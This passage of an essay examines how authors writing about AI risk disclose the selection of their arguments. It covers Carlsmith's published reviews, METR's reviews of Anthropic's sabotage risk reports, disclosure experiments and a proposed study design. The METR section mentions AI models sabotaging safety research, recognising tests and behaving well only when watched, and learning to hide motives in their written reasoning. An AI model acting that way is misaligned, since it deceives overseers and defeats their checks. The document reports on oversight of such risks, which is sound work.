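Carlsmith discloses a related bias in his report. The people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them, and so is he, since he chose to work on existential risk. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this but found it difficult.

An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to have the review published in this format. Readers can work out how a 13th estimate would affect the median, which would be 2% if the economist's estimate was at or below 2%, 3.5% if it was at or above 3.5%, and the estimate itself if it was in between. They can't work out what the economist argued, which might include a point that nobody else raised. Carlsmith mentions the missing review, so readers at least know that the 12 aren't everyone who reviewed the report.

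According to the review form, Open Philanthropy planned to share reviewers' answers with Carlsmith by default, but reviewers could email private comments to a member of its staff. This option may have encouraged franker criticism, but readers of the published reviews wouldn't see those comments.

Authors can also alter critics' numbers when they clean up the data. In the superforecasters' spreadsheet, one person answered ".01%" to several questions, and Carlsmith thought other entries, such as "No answer" or "Less than .5%", fit that person's written review better. He discussed this with Good Judgment, made the changes and described them in a note. The changes may well be right, but an author who edits his critics' answers has an interest in the result, and the note lets readers check his edits.

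### Outside reviews of an AI company's risk reports

AI companies have a stronger motive than an essayist to choose gentle critics, because their reports concern products they sell. Reviewers also need information that the companies keep from the public. Anthropic has published reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from particular Claude models is very low, and has let the evaluation group METR review the reports.

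The first, in 2025, was about whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own to sabotage something important, such as safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low. METR's reviewers saw the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft review by an internal team, and written answers to a list of assumptions they wanted to confirm. They could publish the list but not the answers. To check the answers for misrepresentation, they had also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time they published.

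METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first told the reviewers that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR still disagreed on some points, and thought Anthropic was too confident that a model couldn't recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. Anthropic (2025) replied that it largely agreed with this review and with its own team's review, but didn't endorse every concern. It published the report without waiting to settle the concerns, and released both reviews with it.

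An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, and many of the others are gone because Anthropic fixed them. Readers get a better report, but those who see only the final review would underestimate how many problems an outside reviewer found in the company's first attempt.

METR (2026) handled this better when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the 11 February version and another of the version revised by 3 March. The second review drops two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends that readers use the first review because it shows what the reviewers thought of the case as they first received it.

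That review also contains a good example of a true statement that misleads. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff in a survey believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR suspects that the follow-up may have put pressure on them. "None of 16" and "five of 16, until we asked them again" are both accurate, but readers would discount them by very different amounts. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, and METR set them beside the claim.

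The reviewers saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They thought the removals were justified, though part of one passage could have been public. They also thought the passages made little difference to their conclusions. But they relied on other things Anthropic had told them privately, and they didn't review whether each of these should have been in the report. In some cases they dropped an objection after Anthropic answered it privately, so readers know it was dropped but often can't judge whether it should have been.

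METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning for several supporting claims. In May, METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic report more harshly. That report covered the risk of a model automating research and development. METR judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

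This verdict is somewhat reassuring about whether the model is dangerous, but less so about whether to trust the company's next report. The later evidence also wasn't available when the model came out, so METR's agreement in May is little help in judging whether the case for releasing it was good enough in February.

### Favourable reviews and vetoes

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's February review. METR describes the veto as part of a pilot arrangement and hopes to replace it with a right only to remove sensitive details. METR published the review with one minor point reworded. METR had also been free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, which weakened the veto because outsiders could notice if no review appeared.

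Suppose a reviewer approves a sound case 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, and a reader starts out 50% confident that the case is sound. If a company announces one reviewer and then publishes an approving review, her confidence should rise to 73%. If no review appears after the announcement because the company vetoes every critical one, it should fall to 22%.

Suppose the company quietly asks four independent reviewers and publishes one approving review if it gets any. It will almost always get one if the case is sound, but it will also get one 76% of the time if the case isn't, so the reader's confidence that the case is sound should rise to only 57%. As with arguments, she needs to know how many reviews the company had to choose from. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with METR, whose reviews contain plenty of criticism, but a reader of an unfamiliar company's report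 or an unfamiliar author's essay can't rule it out.

Letting someone else choose the reviewer would also help. Since April 2026, Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the trust hadn't requested a review for the August 2026 report, and says that in its place he would request one at least for the next report.

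### What the author has to decide

An author who wants to publish reviews should settle the rules before asking anyone, while he doesn't yet know which rules would suit him.

An author can pick the critics himself, but readers will trust the choice more if someone who disagrees with him picks at least half. He should look for people likely to attack different premises, since five reviewers who all think that AI will arrive late will tell him the same thing. He should report how many people he asked, how many replied, and whether anyone paid them. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, for instance because a sceptic who finds the whole subject silly is unlikely to spend a week reviewing the case.

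Only the reviewer should be able to stop a review from being published. An author who needs to show a critic secret information can keep the right to remove specific facts from the review, but should mark each gap and let the reviewer say whether the removed facts affected the verdict. The author should also announce the reviewers' names at the start, if they agree, so that readers can notice if a review is missing. A reviewer who doesn't want the whole review published may still let the author publish its estimate or main objection.

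The full reviews should be on the same page as the case, or one click away, with a summary near the top. Carlsmith's report, the 12 reviews and the superforecasters' forecasts appeared in separate places. Someone who opens only the report sees his estimate of 5%, later raised to over 10%, and can miss that one reviewer estimated 0.00002% and another more than 77%. A line under the abstract with the range, the median and a link would prevent this.

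An author who fixes a mistake that a reviewer found should keep the original review and add a note about the fix, as METR did by publishing both of its versions. Otherwise, the reviewers who prompted the most fixes will seem to have found few mistakes.

Authors usually have the last word, and Carlsmith's replies appear inside his reviewers' comments. The replies are often helpful, and some concede a point, but a reader who sees an answer after every objection may assume that the author has won. Soares gave a few quick answers to Carlsmith's replies, and the published text includes Rob Bensinger's summaries of some of these answers. An author can offer every reviewer the chance to answer the author's replies, with a word limit so that the discussion ends.

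If the author of the earlier post about AI systems resisting shutdown followed these rules, he might write:

> I asked ten people to review this post. A critic of mine chose five, and I chose five who had written about the subject. I paid nobody. Seven sent reviews, and six let me publish them in full below, each followed by my reply and the reviewer's answer. The seventh let me say only that her estimate was 30%. Before reading the reviews, I expected their median estimate to be 55%. It was 45%. I have lowered my own estimate from 65% to 58%, mostly because two reviewers convinced me that companies will build fewer systems with long-term goals than I had assumed.

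If he changes his estimate again a year later, he should date the change and invite the reviewers to respond, since some of them may have changed their minds too.

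## Testing whether readers change their beliefs or only trust the author more

Someone who reads an essay on AI risk along with six critical reviews may change her mind about the risk, or she may keep the belief the essay gave her and only think better of the author for printing the reviews. Researchers have to measure these effects separately to find out whether the conventions work.

### Belief, trust and tracking

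Belief in the claim is the probability a reader gives it. Trust in the author is how competent, honest and well-meaning the reader thinks the author is. Tracking depends on how differently readers treat texts with heavily selected arguments and texts with lightly selected ones, so an experiment with a single text can measure belief and trust but not tracking.

Belief and trust can move in opposite directions. A reader may trust an author more for admitting that he left out nine objections, yet believe his claim less because she now knows they exist. If she instead believes the claim more because she trusts him more, this is a trust effect. It does little harm if he showed her nearly all the arguments, but it leaves her further from the truth if he cherry-picked them.

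A fall in belief doesn't by itself show that the disclosure worked. If the author chose the arguments fairly, a disclosure that makes readers doubt them leaves readers with less accurate beliefs.

### What an unfair author can't copy

An unfair author can write a modest header as easily as a fair one can. Suppose half the authors a reader comes across are fair. If nine in ten of both the fair and unfair authors write a modest header, she should still think an author who writes one has a 50% chance of being fair. Now suppose four in five fair authors publish a full list of the arguments they found, but only one in five unfair authors do. Seeing a list should raise her estimate to 80%, and not seeing one should lower it to 20%.

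Disclosures that readers can check will deter unfair authors from lying, but only if critics actually check them. If an author says he found nine objections and lists them, any critic who knows of a tenth that he obviously read can expose him. If a false list gains him as much credibility as ten hours of work would, and exposure would lose him as much as 100 hours would gain, the risk will deter him only if he thinks the chance of exposure is at least 10%.

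A disclosure can also deter unfair authors if it takes them more time than it takes fair ones. Suppose any author would spend up to ten hours to look fair. If a disclosure takes everyone four hours, both kinds of author will make it, and if it takes everyone 14 hours, neither will. It separates them only if it takes the fair author less than ten hours and the unfair author more. A long search or a hundred endnotes therefore proves little, because an unfair author can put in the same effort.

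Letting a hostile critic publish next to the essay barely hurts a case that can survive the criticism, but it can ruin one that depends on readers not hearing the objections.

### Silence as bad news

If honest authors can prove that they are fair, perhaps readers can infer that those who say nothing are unfair. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, called unravelling, in 1981.

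Suppose equal numbers of sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A seller can disclose his product's quality or stay silent, but he can't lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers have average products, at 3, then sellers with a 4 or 5 will disclose. The remaining silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers should now assume a 2, and sellers with a 3 will disclose. The products still undisclosed average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 will disclose too. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so buyers should assume that a silent seller has a 1.

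A reader of an essay should assume that an author who doesn't give his tally of arguments has the worst possible tally. Every author with a better one would then publish it, so disclosure wouldn't need to be compulsory.

The argument assumes that disclosing is free and that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. But many essayists have never counted their arguments. Suppose half of the sellers don't know their own number and so can't disclose it, and that their numbers average 3. Buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are withholding a 1 or a 2, so a perfectly rational buyer should guess about 2.6 when a seller is silent. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by keeping quiet. On a forum where few authors count their arguments, a missing tally is only a slightly bad sign, but it becomes a worse one as more authors publish theirs.

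### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple game. A sender sees a secret number and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more for a higher guess, and the receiver earns more for an accurate one. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender said nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

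Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a similar game with 120 students, who played 50 rounds without feedback. For half of the students, the sender had one secret number from 1 to 5. For the other half, he had two and could show both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected that a sender who showed only one of his two numbers would look suspicious.

| Secret number | Share shown, senders with one number | Share shown, senders with two numbers |
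|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |

If unravelling had worked fully, senders would have shown every number except perhaps the 1s. But senders who had only one number showed fewer than a third of their 2s. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.79, but receivers guessed 2.25. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 3, so receivers made about 60% of the necessary correction. That is close to the two-thirds in most versions of the urn experiment, which Farina also worked on.

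Receivers did worse with two numbers. They guessed 2.58 for hidden numbers that averaged between 1.83 and 1.91, so they made less than 40% of the needed correction. Senders showed exactly one number in more than a third of rounds. In 78% of those rounds they showed the higher number, in about 10% the two were equal, and in the rest they showed the lower one. Even so, receivers' guesses for a hidden number were about as high when the other number was shown as when both were hidden.

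The senders overestimated how suspicious receivers would be. They thought receivers would guess 1.75 for a hidden number if the sender showed the other one, and 1.97 if the sender showed neither. This probably explains why they revealed more of their 1s and 2s than senders with a single number did. Given how receivers actually guessed, they would have earned more by revealing less.

A writer who reports how many arguments he found for his claim, but not how many he found against it, is much like a sender who shows one number. Readers may take the count he gives as a sign of openness and not ask about the missing one. But writers who overestimate how suspicious readers are may publish both counts anyway. A norm of disclosure could therefore improve what authors publish even if readers never learn to interpret a missing count.

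Feedback helps. Farina and Leccese report that senders came close to disclosing everything in one version of Jin and colleagues' game, where players switched roles and learned the result after each round. But readers of an essay rarely find out what its author left out, and most have never had to decide what to leave out of one.

Authors keep quiet for reasons besides readers' credulity. Farina and Leccese also cite an experiment in which a computer played the receiver, so nobody could profit from a receiver's credulity, yet unravelling was still incomplete. They cite other studies that found companies withholding information in markets such as restaurants, packaged food and films. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A forum could do this for essays by displaying "The author gave no count of arguments" wherever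 a count is missing, because a notice is harder to overlook than a blank.

### Admitting a mistake

Silence hurts an author only if readers notice it. Admitting a flaw could hurt the author more, because readers may decide the author is incompetent.

*Disclose your flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) tested how admitting an error affects readers' trust in a science blogger who had made too sweeping a claim about some research. Compared with participants who didn't see the blogger admit the error, those who did thought the blogger was less expert but more honest and better-intentioned. Glessmer (2024) cites the study in a blog post about students' trust in their teachers.

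Overgeneralising is a more relevant flaw than most because it resembles leaving out the objections to a claim. A reader who reacted the same way to an essay on AI risk would be more confident that the author meant what he wrote, but less confident that he had found the important arguments. Overall, her belief in his claim could become stronger or weaker, and ratings of the blogger's character can't show which.

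Other researchers have also found that admitting mistakes or failures improves an author's image. In the University of Houston's *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, the psychologist Adam Fetterman describes five experiments on scientists who admit that their findings were wrong, and says the admission can make people see them more favourably. According to the University of Michigan's *When scientists share their failures, the public trusts them more* (2025), people saw scientists who discussed their failures on social media as more honest and caring.

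Comparing groups of readers is safer than asking readers whether a disclosure influenced them. Students at LTH didn't report that teachers' openness about themselves had much effect on how trustworthy the teachers seemed. This surprised Glessmer, who wondered whether the survey had asked the wrong questions.

### Humble scientists

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) measured belief as well as trust. They ran five studies with 2,034 people in the United States. Intellectual humility here means being aware that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong.

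In one study, 317 people read about Susan Moore, a fictional scientist researching treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague called her "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague called her unafraid to assert what she knows. The neutral version had neither remark. On a seven-point scale, trust in her was 6.4 in the humble version, 6.2 in the neutral one and 5.6 in the arrogant one. The difference between humble and neutral could be due to chance, so arrogance seems to have lowered trust more than humility raised it.

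The pattern was similar when 369 people read about a psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents, although this time humility clearly helped too (6.5, against 6.0 for neutral and 5.3 for arrogant). Belief in the research also depended on the scientist's character, averaging 4.5 for the humble scientist and 4.2 for the arrogant one. A third experiment, on a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants, found nearly the same gap in belief. When she was humble, 36% of readers asked for information about changing their diet, compared with 21% when she was arrogant.

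This is a trust effect that carries over into belief, since each version presented the same research and changed only the description of the scientist. It may be reasonable to give humble people's findings more credit, because they may work more carefully. But a clever arguer could gain the same credit by having a friend call him humble, without presenting any more arguments.

In the last study, the scientist had to show humility herself. The 679 participants, chosen to match the US census, each read one of four interviews about taking a break from social media.

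| What the scientist talked about besides the findings | Trust in the scientist (out of 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Changing her mind and sharing credit | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust were too small to rule out chance, perhaps because trust was already above six out of seven. Belief fell clearly when the scientist discussed the limits of the methods or the results. Talking about her own open-mindedness had no detectable effect on trust or belief, although readers saw her as humbler.

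People who learn that a study is weaker than it sounded should believe it less. The two statements about limits therefore "backfired", as Koetke and colleagues put it, only for a scientist who wants people to follow her advice. It is encouraging that these readers reacted at all, because the earlier trial found no detectable fall in confidence among clinicians who read about the limitations of medical reviews. But their study didn't compare minor limits with serious ones, so we can't tell whether readers reacted by the right amount.

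The table suggests that an author's remarks about his evidence can make readers less convinced, and that he can make remarks about his character without that risk, though they are useless to readers. An author who wants only to persuade would therefore choose the remarks about character.

### Advisers who disclose a bias

Disclosure can also change how authors behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who gain if the client gets something wrong. It found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict of interest, and that advisers can become more biased after disclosing it.

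Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations for the extra bias. The adviser may feel morally entitled to exaggerate because he has warned the client. He may also exaggerate because he expects her to discount his advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their follow-up studies of both mechanisms.

Suppose an adviser who is paid for high guesses would normally overstate the value of a jar of coins by $3. After disclosing how he is paid, he overstates it by $6. Even though his client subtracts $2 to allow for his bias, her guess is $4 too high, compared with $3 too high without the disclosure.

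An author who writes "I work for an AI safety organisation, so read this with caution" may feel free to leave out some objections, because he has warned readers to expect selection without promising to limit it. Stating how many arguments he found and how many he shows leaves him less freedom. If he writes that he found nine arguments against his claim and shows none of them, he can't leave out any more, and he would have to falsify the count to look better.

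In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They argue that requiring advisers to disclose can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. Writers on AI risk also compete for readers. But clients eventually learn how much money was in the jar, and readers have no similar way to catch an essayist exaggerating the risk of extinction.

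Laboratory evidence on whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps is mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most biased authors aren't lying, and many don't know they are biased, so a disclosure gives their readers less to react to. Other researchers think feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm outside the laboratory.

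### Conflicts of interest in medical abstracts

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested how these disclosures affected 354 French general practitioners. They used abstracts from 75 real drug trials with favourable conclusions. Drug companies had funded all the trials, and each trial had at least one author with financial ties to the industry. Each doctor read one abstract that disclosed neither the funder nor the conflicts, only the funder, or both.

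Doctors rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 with only the funder disclosed, and 3.2 with both the funder and the conflicts of interest disclosed. Compared with no disclosure, disclosing both lowered confidence by 0.4 points (95% interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4) and the perceived benefit of the treatment by 0.8 points (from a fall of 1.7 to almost no change).

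Buffel du Vaure and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which turned out to be about 1.3 points. They acknowledge that a smaller effect could easily exist. The doctors were also unusually well placed to be suspicious because they all taught or did research part-time, and their confidence was already low without any disclosure.

All 75 trials used in the study by Buffel du Vaure and colleagues had industry funding and favourable conclusions, so the study can't show whether disclosure makes doctors doubt the more biased trials more. An earlier study by Kesselheim, which they cite, comes closer, finding that reporting industry funding made readers think less of a trial whatever its quality. This could be reasonable, because a trial that looks rigorous may also have hidden bias, but it isn't evidence that readers doubt the more biased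 trials more.

The clearest evidence of tracking still comes from games that use balls in urns or bins. Besides the urn experiment, there is the study with red and blue bins, published as *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*. Degan, Li and Xie (2023) report there that decision-makers mostly responded to selection in the direction that theory predicts. Those players knew the selection rule or could deduce it, whereas readers in the medical studies learned only that someone had a motive to select.

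### An experiment with texts about AI risk

None of these experiments tested a disclosure in a text about AI risk. The Harvard survey of people's views before and after a talk on the subject didn't either, since everyone heard the same talk. Someone may have run such a test elsewhere, but it would still be worth repeating, and the basic design is simple.

The researchers start with a claim such as "AI systems more capable than people would resist being switched off". They ask someone who accepts it and someone who rejects it to collect 20 arguments together. Suppose 11 favour the claim and nine oppose it. The same writer turns every argument into a passage of about 100 words, so that style and length don't differ between versions.

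The heavily selected text contains the five most convincing arguments in favour. The lightly selected text contains five that a computer draws at random from all 20, with a new draw for each reader so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky combination. A typical draw has three arguments for the claim and two against. The researchers then randomly assign each reader to one of the two texts, with or without a disclosure at the top. In the heavily selected text, the disclosure says:

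> I found 20 arguments about this claim, 11 for it and nine against. I find the five below the most convincing of the 11.

In the other text, the last sentence becomes "A computer picked the five below at random from all 20." Both disclosures are true, so the researchers don't have to deceive anyone.

In the pool model, a reader who takes the arguments at face value would give the claim an 88% probability after the heavily selected text and 60% after a typical random one. Knowing the tally should bring both estimates to 69%, lowering the first by 19 points and raising the second by nine. Real readers will change their estimates much less, but a disclosure that reflects how the arguments were selected should still bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

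After reading, people rate how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, and how expert, honest and well-meaning the author is. They should also estimate how many opposing arguments the author left out, to check whether they noticed the disclosure, since anyone who missed it can't use it. Researchers could question them again a month later to see whether the effect lasts.

### How many readers it takes

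Detecting a change in tracking takes many more readers than detecting a change in belief. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 784 readers, half of whom see the disclosure, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in belief at the 5% significance level.

Measuring tracking requires comparing two shifts, one for each text. Each shift has its own random error, and the errors add up. Detecting a five-point difference between the shifts therefore takes about 784 readers in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in total. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take four times as many, about 12,500.

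The assumed standard deviation of 25 points is realistic. The French doctors' confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 2.6 to 2.7 on a ten-point scale, or 26 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. With a standard deviation of 27, each group would need about 915 readers.

The researchers can reduce the number of readers they need by asking for an estimate before people read the text. If the estimates before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, about 400 readers per group are enough. But people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so it would be better to ask for the first estimate a few days earlier, among other questions.

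Two more groups would help isolate the trust effect. Each would read one of the same two texts under a header that doesn't say how the arguments were selected, such as "This is a complicated subject and I may be missing something." If that header raises trust and belief as much as the real disclosure does, readers are responding to the author's modesty.

The researchers should write down in advance how they will interpret the results. These are some of the possibilities, with invented numbers for the effect of the disclosure:

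| Belief after heavily selected text | Belief after lightly selected text | Trust in the author | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 8 points | No change | Rises or falls | The disclosure tracks selection |
| Falls 5 points | Falls 5 points | Falls | Readers doubt everything more |
| No change | No change | Rises | The author only looks fairer |
| Rises 4 points | Rises 4 points | Rises | Trust carries over into belief |

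A blogger with 800 willing readers could run a smaller version by giving them all the same essay and showing a disclosure to a random half. This would test whether the disclosure changes what readers of that essay believe, but not whether the change depends on how selectively the arguments were chosen. If belief fell by five points, the blogger couldn't tell whether readers had corrected for the selection or had become more doubtful in general.

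The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the five best arguments against the claim, because readers might discount an alarming author who discloses how the arguments were selected but forgive a reassuring author who does the same, or the reverse.

### A benchmark when nobody knows the answer

The difference between the two shifts shows whether a disclosure tracks selection, but not whether readers discount the arguments enough. To judge that, the researchers would need to know what readers should believe, and nobody knows the true probability that advanced AI would resist being switched off.

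Researchers can compare readers' estimates with those of a separate benchmark group that reads all 20 arguments in random order. Suppose the benchmark group averages 45%, while readers of the heavily selected text average 60% without the disclosure and 54% with it. Selection then put readers 15 points too high, and the disclosure removed six of those points, or 40% of the error. If readers of the lightly selected text go from 47% to 46%, they also move slightly closer to the benchmark. With 784 people in the benchmark group, its average would have a margin of error of about two points.

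The 45% is what similar readers believe when nobody selects from the list for them, not a measure of the truth. It can therefore show how much the selection distorted readers' beliefs, but not whether the 20 arguments are any good. The list is also a selection. If the two people who assembled it missed the best objection, the benchmark is too high, and a disclosure that makes readers more suspicious than the benchmark group could be improving their beliefs. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting critics from both sides add arguments before the experiment begins.

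Reading 20 arguments is also tiring, so people in the benchmark group may skim the later ones or count arguments without noticing that several share a premise. The researchers could spread the reading over two or three days, group the arguments that share a premise, and check whether people who read them in different orders reach different averages. If those averages differ a lot, the benchmark is too unstable to measure a five-point error.

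Averages can also hide readers' mistakes. If half of the readers ignore the disclosure and the other half dismiss the essay, their average may be 45% by accident. The researchers should therefore compare the spread of answers in each group as well as the averages.

A second experiment could use questions with known answers. The researchers would choose, for example, 40 recently resolved questions about AI test scores or company revenues whose answers few people remember. They would collect arguments written before the answers came out, prepare texts with heavily and lightly selected arguments for each question, and score readers on how close their probabilities were to the outcomes. This would measure accuracy directly, without relying on other readers' opinions.

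Such questions are easier to judge than the chance of an AI takeover, and readers may be more willing to correct an estimate of revenue than a belief about the end of humanity. If a disclosure brought readers closer to the truth on the 40 questions and closer to the whole-pool group on AI takeover, that would be good evidence that it works. If it helped only with the 40 questions, researchers would have to find out whether the takeover arguments are harder to discount or the whole-pool group is a poor guide to what readers should believe.

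## Judging the disclosures in published arguments about AI risk

Until someone runs such an experiment, readers can put five questions to any piece about AI risk:

1. What did the author search?
2. How many arguments did the author leave out, on each side?
3. Who chose the objections?
4. Did any objection move the author's stated estimate?
5. What could an outsider check?

Most of these questions take a minute or two to answer. Authors who describe their search usually do it on the first page, in a footnote or in the acknowledgements. The critic probably worded an objection that comes with a name and a quotation, while the author probably worded one that begins with "some people say". For the fourth question, a reader can look for an estimate before the objections and compare it with the one in the conclusion. For the fifth, she can pick the claim the conclusion most depends on, follow its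 link, and see whether it leads to anyone outside the author's organisation.

The answers grade only the disclosure. An author can do badly on all five and still be right about AI.

### Five texts, five questions

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. An online supplement answers readers' questions chapter by chapter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will soon lead to runaway progress. The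 International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments.

For the essays by Amodei and Naam, the entries below describe the opening pages, where a disclosure helps readers most.

| Text | What the author searched | Arguments left out | Who chose the objections | Effect on an estimate | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
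| Yudkowsky and Soares | Doesn't say | No count, but the website covers objections that the book omits | The authors | Gives no probability | The reasoning and the historical examples |
| Amodei | Doesn't say | No count | Amodei | Two developments changed his position, but he doesn't say by how much | An outside investigation of one incident, but little of what he sees inside his company |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doesn't say | No count, but they say they don't answer counterarguments one by one | The authors | Give no probability | Research on how earlier technologies spread |
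| Naam | Doesn't say, but links to sources | No count | Naam | "I could be wrong", without a probability | The charts, and the calculation behind his main claim |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research, within a stated scope | No count, but the scope excludes some kinds of risk | The writers, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies | Gives no overall probability, but describes where experts disagree | The references and the list of contributors |

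None of the five gives a tally of arguments, which is what a reader would need most in the pool model. On the third question, the four texts by individual authors fall short of Carlsmith's report, whose reviewers worded their own objections and attached numbers to them. The international report does better than those four because its writers had to answer to people they hadn't picked. Readers can also see from its stated scope which kinds of risk to look for elsewhere, but the writers still decided which studies to cite within that scope.

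### Answering objections, or admitting that you haven't

Yudkowsky and Soares had limited space in the book and much more on the website. A reader who thinks of an objection halfway through a chapter can look for it in the online supplement, which brings the book closer to a full list of objections than the other texts by individual authors. But Yudkowsky and Soares worded both the questions and the replies, so a reader who finds her objection there can't tell whether they chose its strongest version or the one that was easiest to answer. She can test this with the objection she takes most seriously, by reading the reply and then looking up how someone who holds the objection responds.

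Narayanan and Kapoor took the opposite approach. They say near the start that they are setting out a worldview, and that they haven't tried to answer each counterargument because doing so would have made the essay several times longer. From these few sentences, readers learn something about how the arguments were selected. The essay includes the arguments that make up Narayanan and Kapoor's view and omits a large literature on the other side. Someone who reads nothing else on the subject has been fairly warned that the essay gives only one side.

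The note discloses more about selection than the supplement does, even though the supplement contains far more argument. A reader could easily think the reverse, because hundreds of answered questions look thorough. Later in his essay, Amodei makes a similar point about his own company, Anthropic, whose reports on its models run to hundreds of pages. He admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who grades AI companies on their documentation, discusses this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and concludes that page count does not measure completeness.

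Narayanan and Kapoor could easily have disclosed more by listing, without replies, the ten counterarguments they considered most serious. The list would have fitted on a page. Their later joint statement with the "AI 2027" team partly made up for the omission, but readers of the original essay may never see it.

They could also have said what would make them give up the view. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a crux, but he gives no date or probability for it and doesn't say in the keynote which observation would count as a discontinuity. He also argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. So readers know that a lab announcement alone wouldn't change his mind about jobs, but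 have to guess what would change his mind about the framework.

### The same evidence in two essays

Amodei and Naam published in the same month and disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. One of Naam's main arguments is that progress shows no sign of accelerating. Both rely partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own research, so a reader can compare how they select from overlapping evidence.

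In his opening pages, Amodei gives no figure for the acceleration. He links to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, but a reader who follows the links finds only the companies' own claims about it.

Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability took a person about 15 minutes, and July's result was close to the average for the first seven months of the year. He also reports both that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks at Anthropic and that it completed none of them entirely by itself, although these two facts support different conclusions.

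Naam includes so much information that readers can also see where he is selective. He wants to show that AI does worse on real research than on benchmarks. METR estimated that one model, Mythos Preview, could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people three hours, which is 12 times OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. Naam instead highlights a 16-fold gap, based on a four-hour figure that he projects for a newer model from a different index, and a 44-fold gap, based on the 11 hours that the "AI 2027" scenario forecast. Only the 12-fold gap is based on a direct test of a model on METR's tasks, and readers have to calculate it themselves. There may, however, be good reasons to prefer newer models.

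He also concedes that the comparison isn't like for like, because OpenAI's researchers work on different tasks from those in METR's test. He expects this to explain some of the gap but doesn't say how much. The objection is a good one, but he doesn't adjust his estimate for it, and he still concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. If the difference in tasks explained even a quarter of a 12-fold gap, the remaining gap would be ninefold, which is below his minimum of ten.

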